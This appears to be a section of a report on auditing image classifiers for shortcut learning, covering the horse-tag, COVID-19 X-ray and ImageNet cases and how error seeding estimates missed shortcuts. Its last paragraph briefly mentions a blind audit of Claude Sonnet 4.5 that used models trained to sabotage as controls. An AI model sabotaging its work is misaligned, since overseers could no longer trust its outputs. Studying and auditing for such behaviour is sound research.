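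Alavi points out that the bound covers only the kinds of edit that the developer tried, one at a time. It doesn't cover combinations of edits, which can change a prediction even when no single edit does. Suppose a linear model gives 3 points to the valid feature and 2 points to each of two shortcuts, and all three normally agree. Reversing one shortcut leaves a total of 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, so the prediction doesn't change. Reversing both gives 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the prediction becomes wrong. An auditor who edits one shortcut at a time and looks only at the predicted class would miss both. Alavi observed this kind of failure in image networks with four planted shortcuts. Measuring the change in the model's score avoids it, since either edit alone lowers the score from 7 to 3.

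Edits can show that a model depends on a particular cue, which data alone often can't. But a person or a tool has to propose the edit. A language model can do this using knowledge from outside the audited model and its data. The impossibility results don't apply to that knowledge, though the language model may still not suggest the right cue.

Causal knowledge doesn't always settle whether a cue is acceptable either. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide wouldn't change the light, so the correlation is spurious in the causal sense, but it is stable enough to be useful.

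## Shortcuts found in real models and what planted tests say about them

Researchers have found many shortcuts that nobody planted, sometimes through a tool and sometimes because a person distrusted the data or studied the model's errors. These discoveries can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because nobody knows how many shortcuts the same searches missed. Researchers can measure a miss rate by planting shortcuts, but the planted ones are mostly easier to find than natural ones. Error seeding, a technique from software testing, combines the two kinds of evidence.

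### The copyright tag in horse photographs

A heatmap tool gave the first sign of the horse shortcut. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* compared a neural network with an older design, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC, a public set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 81.6% and 80.5%, so the scores did not reveal a problem. But on some photographs the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

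The researchers then edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are much better evidence than the heatmap, because heatmaps often raise false alarms.

The neural network had a shortcut of its own. The researchers had padded the photographs into squares by repeating the border pixels. For airplanes this usually produced a band of plain blue, which the network learned to use. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut. They found it only when SpRAy, their method for clustering heatmaps, showed unusually distinct groups for airplanes. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

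### COVID-19 X-rays

Researchers suspected the COVID-19 data before they found the shortcut. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that many published models had learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any systematic difference between the sources would therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly. The discovery of the chest-drain shortcut also began with a person, a radiologist who studied a model's errors. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes the first step in finding a shortcut as recognising that one might exist.

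To test their suspicion, DeGrave and colleagues trained similar models. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones from a single American hospital. On X-rays from Spain, the models lost half of their predictive performance. Simpler models showed the same drop. The drop also persisted when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so mismatched labels did not explain it.

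The new data showed that something was wrong but not what. Heatmaps suggested possible causes, including the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. An image generator trained to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and vice versa often altered the same markers and edges. It also changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, so the data contained some valid information.

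DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers' effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image. When they swapped random patches of the same size, at most four of 1,000 swaps had a larger effect. This is very strong evidence of reliance on the marker, although the published figures are for one pair of images.

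They also warn that testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. Neural networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in data from new hospitals, and some differences in patient positioning appeared in both datasets. A model could therefore keep part of its accuracy at a new hospital by relying on these cues.

Removing the markers would not have solved the problem either. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) reports that shortcuts remained in COVID-19 data even after other researchers had removed everything except the lungs from the images. The suspected cause was differences in contrast and sharpness, which vary with the X-ray machine and its settings.

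### Hundreds of shortcuts in ImageNet

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 classes of ImageNet without a list of suspected cues. For each class they found the main directions along which a network's representation of the training images varied. The score for class *k* then splits into a constant and one contribution from each direction *l*:

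*f*ₖ(*x*) = constant + Σ_*l* *α*_l(*x*)

A person looked at ten directions per class. For each, they saw an image synthesised to maximise *α*_l, the five training images where it was highest, and heatmaps. They marked the direction as spurious if all of these mainly showed something other than the object. The network had been trained to resist adversarial changes, because synthesised images from ordinary networks look like noise.

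This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained in 233 classes. The network associated bird feeders with hummingbirds, graffiti with freight cars, and eucalyptus leaves with koalas.

To check their finds, Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs that showed the cue but not the object, 75 for each of 100 of the features. They then measured how well a classifier's score for the class separated these photographs from photographs of the object. A classifier that ignored the cues should have an AUC close to 1. The network used in the search averaged 0.63. A large standard network, ConvNeXt-L, averaged 0.80, so the shortcuts were not unique to the network used in the search. However, the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had labelled as the missing object, so the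 test shows that the failures exist but not how common they are.

The check also showed that a cue can be hard to name. Many of the photographs that strongly activated the "bird feeder" direction showed red flowers, not feeders.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, searched ImageNet automatically. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, 196 in this case, and can run with some of them missing. The researchers removed one patch at a time and recorded how much the model's confidence in the correct class fell. They then computed

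score = largest fall outside the object's box / largest fall inside it

where the box is a rectangle that people had drawn around the object. A score above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box. Some high scores came from watermarks, which would be real shortcuts.

Removing a patch is an intervention, so the method avoids some of the problems of heatmaps. But a patch outside the box can be a legitimate cue. Kang and colleagues inspected several hundred high-scoring images and found that some had badly drawn boxes. In one photograph of rapeseed, the box covered only a few plants in a field full of them. Other high scores came from images of small objects, such as a ping-pong ball, where the model relied on the surrounding scene. The researchers acknowledge that they have not validated the scores against known shortcuts. The method could also miss a cue that covers several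 patches, because removing one patch would leave the rest of the cue visible.

Editing the input is the best check in all these cases, but not every reported shortcut has been tested this way. *MedQA-MM* (2026), which studies shortcuts in medical questions with images, uses paired versions of a question to support one case, involving a patient's race or ethnicity. It treats cases as only qualitative if they lack a controlled test of an edited version.

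### Why these finds give no miss rate

Case reports cover only the shortcuts that somebody found, so the 322 features in ImageNet could be nearly all of the shortcuts of that kind or a small fraction of them.

Repeating a search can at least show that an earlier one missed features. Singla and Feizi, using a looser definition, reported 630 spurious features in ImageNet. Yet Neuhaus and colleagues note that this earlier search reported none for 46 of the 100 classes in their benchmark. It therefore found at most 54 of the benchmark's 100 features, and fewer if the two teams found different features in the same class.

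At least some of the misses were real, since the network used in the earlier search also depended on the cues for hummingbirds, freight cars and koalas. But the comparison doesn't give a miss rate of 46%, because the teams used different networks and criteria, and Neuhaus and colleagues chose the 100 classes from their own finds.

### How planted and natural shortcuts differ

Miss rates from planted tests apply to natural shortcuts only if planted and natural shortcuts are about equally hard to find. The table compares typical examples.

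| Property | Planted shortcuts | Natural shortcuts | Effect on a tool's test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Often in every image of one class | Tag on a fifth of horse photographs | Usually flatters |
| Visibility | Tags, stripes, emojis | Also contrast, sharpness, signs of a patient's sex | Flatters |
| Location | A small, known area | Also image borders, body position, the whole image | Flatters heatmaps |
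| Number | Often one per model | Often several | Mixed |
| Overlap with valid features | Usually little | Often close | Flatters |

**Strength** affects how soon an auditor encounters the cue. If every image in a class has a tag, one image is enough. If a fifth of them do, ten random images have an 89% chance of including a tagged one. Strong reliance also changes the model's output more, which most tools should detect more easily. Slice finders are a partial exception because a perfect correlation leaves no errors for them to group, so a planted test with a perfect correlation would understate what they can do with a weaker one. Natural shortcuts can also be extremely strong, as in the COVID-19 data.

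**Visibility** probably matters most when a person has to interpret the output, and experimenters often plant conspicuous cues. Achara and colleagues planted a less visible one, a patient's sex, in a chest X-ray model. A simple classifier could read sex from that model's internal representation with an AUC of 0.92, and from that of a model trained on balanced data with an AUC of 0.91. A model can therefore represent an attribute without relying on it, so a tool that only checks whether the attribute is represented could raise a false alarm.

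A heatmap is easy to score and read when the shortcut has a fixed location, but a map of a diffuse cue may be of little use even if it is correct. Achara and colleagues tested both kinds of cue by using their maps to suppress the suspicious regions of each image. For photographs of faces, where signs of sex are fairly localised, this raised one network's accuracy on its worst group from 21% to 75%, while randomly rearranged maps left it at 21% on average. For chest X-rays, where the signs seem to be spread across the image, the same treatment raised accuracy only from 26% to 30%, and a second network did slightly worse than before.

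Slice finders found a smaller fraction of the planted slices when a model had several, so a test with one shortcut per model overstates how well they work on models with several. But an auditor who only has to decide whether to trust a model may need to find just one, which is easier when there are more. If a model has five shortcuts and the tool has an independent 30% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 83%. A tool can also lose marks in a planted test for finding a natural shortcut, as probably happened with slice finders on photographs.

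A natural shortcut is harder to recognise as a fault when it overlaps with valid features. A hospital tag has nothing to do with the bones in an X-ray, but eucalyptus leaves belong in a photograph of a koala. A shortcut based on contrast is even harder to recognise, because signs of disease also appear as differences in contrast. A tool could highlight exactly the right part of the lung, and the user would have no reason to suspect a shortcut.

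Natural shortcuts usually come from how somebody collected the data, so an expert who knows that history can guess them. DeGrave and colleagues suspected the COVID-19 models before running any tool, based only on where the X-rays came from. Nobody could guess from a dataset's history that a smiley emoji means "bullfrog". Tests with arbitrary cues may therefore understate what a well-informed auditor can do, even if they overstate what the tool contributes.

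### Estimating what an audit missed

Software testers also need to know how many faults they have missed. In error seeding, also called bebugging, someone plants known faults in a program, and testers search it without knowing which faults are planted. The share of planted faults they find estimates the share of natural faults they find.

Suppose an audit finds 8 of 20 planted faults, or 40%, and also finds 6 natural ones. If natural faults are equally easy to find, those 6 are about 40% of the total, so there are about 6/0.4 = 15 natural faults and the audit missed about 9.

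If natural faults are only half as easy to find, the detection rate for them is 20%. The estimate becomes 6/0.2 = 30 natural faults, with 24 missed. In general,

estimated natural faults = natural faults found / (*r* × detection rate for planted faults)

where *r* is how easy natural faults are to find relative to planted ones. Most of the differences in the table suggest that *r* is below 1 for shortcuts, but nobody has a good estimate of it. Auditors could test their tools on documented natural shortcuts such as the horse tag, but people have already managed to find those, so the resulting *r* would probably be too high.

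The small number of faults also adds uncertainty. Finding 8 out of 20 faults is compatible with a true detection rate of anywhere from about 22% to 61%. Even if *r* is 1, the number of natural faults could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 27, and that range doesn't yet allow for chance in the 6 that the audit found.

The method is also useful when an audit finds no natural faults. The formula then estimates zero faults, which is too reassuring. If the audit has an independent 40% chance of finding each fault, it would miss all of six faults only 4.7% of the time (0.6⁶), so the model is unlikely to have six or more. If the chance is 20%, we can rule out only 14 or more by the same reasoning.

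Planting shortcuts in a neural network is harder than planting bugs in a program. A programmer can insert a bug and later delete it, but planting a shortcut means training the model further or retraining it, which can change the shortcuts it already had. Delzer and Bender describe how networks tend to prefer simple cues when several are available, so an easy planted cue might displace a natural one. Auditors would have to work on a copy of the model and check that each natural shortcut they find is also in the original. They would also need a rule for counting shortcuts, since bird feeders and red flowers could be one shortcut for hummingbirds or two.

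### Planted controls in an audit of X-ray data

Zhang and colleagues audited datasets rather than finished models, but first they tested their tools on planted shortcuts. They randomly divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two groups and altered the contrast or sharpness of one group. Since none of the X-rays showed disease, networks trained to tell the groups apart could succeed only by detecting the alteration.

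Each network then had to pass two tests on a COVID-19 dataset whose positive and negative X-rays came from the same hospitals and period. The first test checked for false alarms. On the original data, where the researchers expected no shortcut, the network's AUC had to be close to 0.5, and the results ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. The second test checked for misses. The researchers planted a difference in contrast or sharpness between positive and negative X-rays, and the networks separated the two groups perfectly.

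The researchers then applied the networks to datasets where they did not know whether shortcuts were present. On COVIDx, a public dataset, the AUC was 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast, which indicates that both could serve as shortcuts. On three datasets curated by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. The researchers also trained a COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx. It scored 1.00 on COVIDx test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three datasets. A classifier trained on the dataset used for the exams scored 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. Contrast and sharpness may not explain the COVIDx classifier's whole drop, because COVIDx may contain other shortcuts.

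The blind audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included similar controls, both models trained to sabotage and versions without that training. In Zhang's audit, the exams make the positive result for COVIDx much more convincing and give some reason to trust the negative results. But the planted differences came from the same image-editing procedure used to train the networks, and real machines may produce subtler ones. The researchers also planted only the two cues they already suspected, so the perfect exam scores can't be used to estimate how many other shortcuts the datasets contain.
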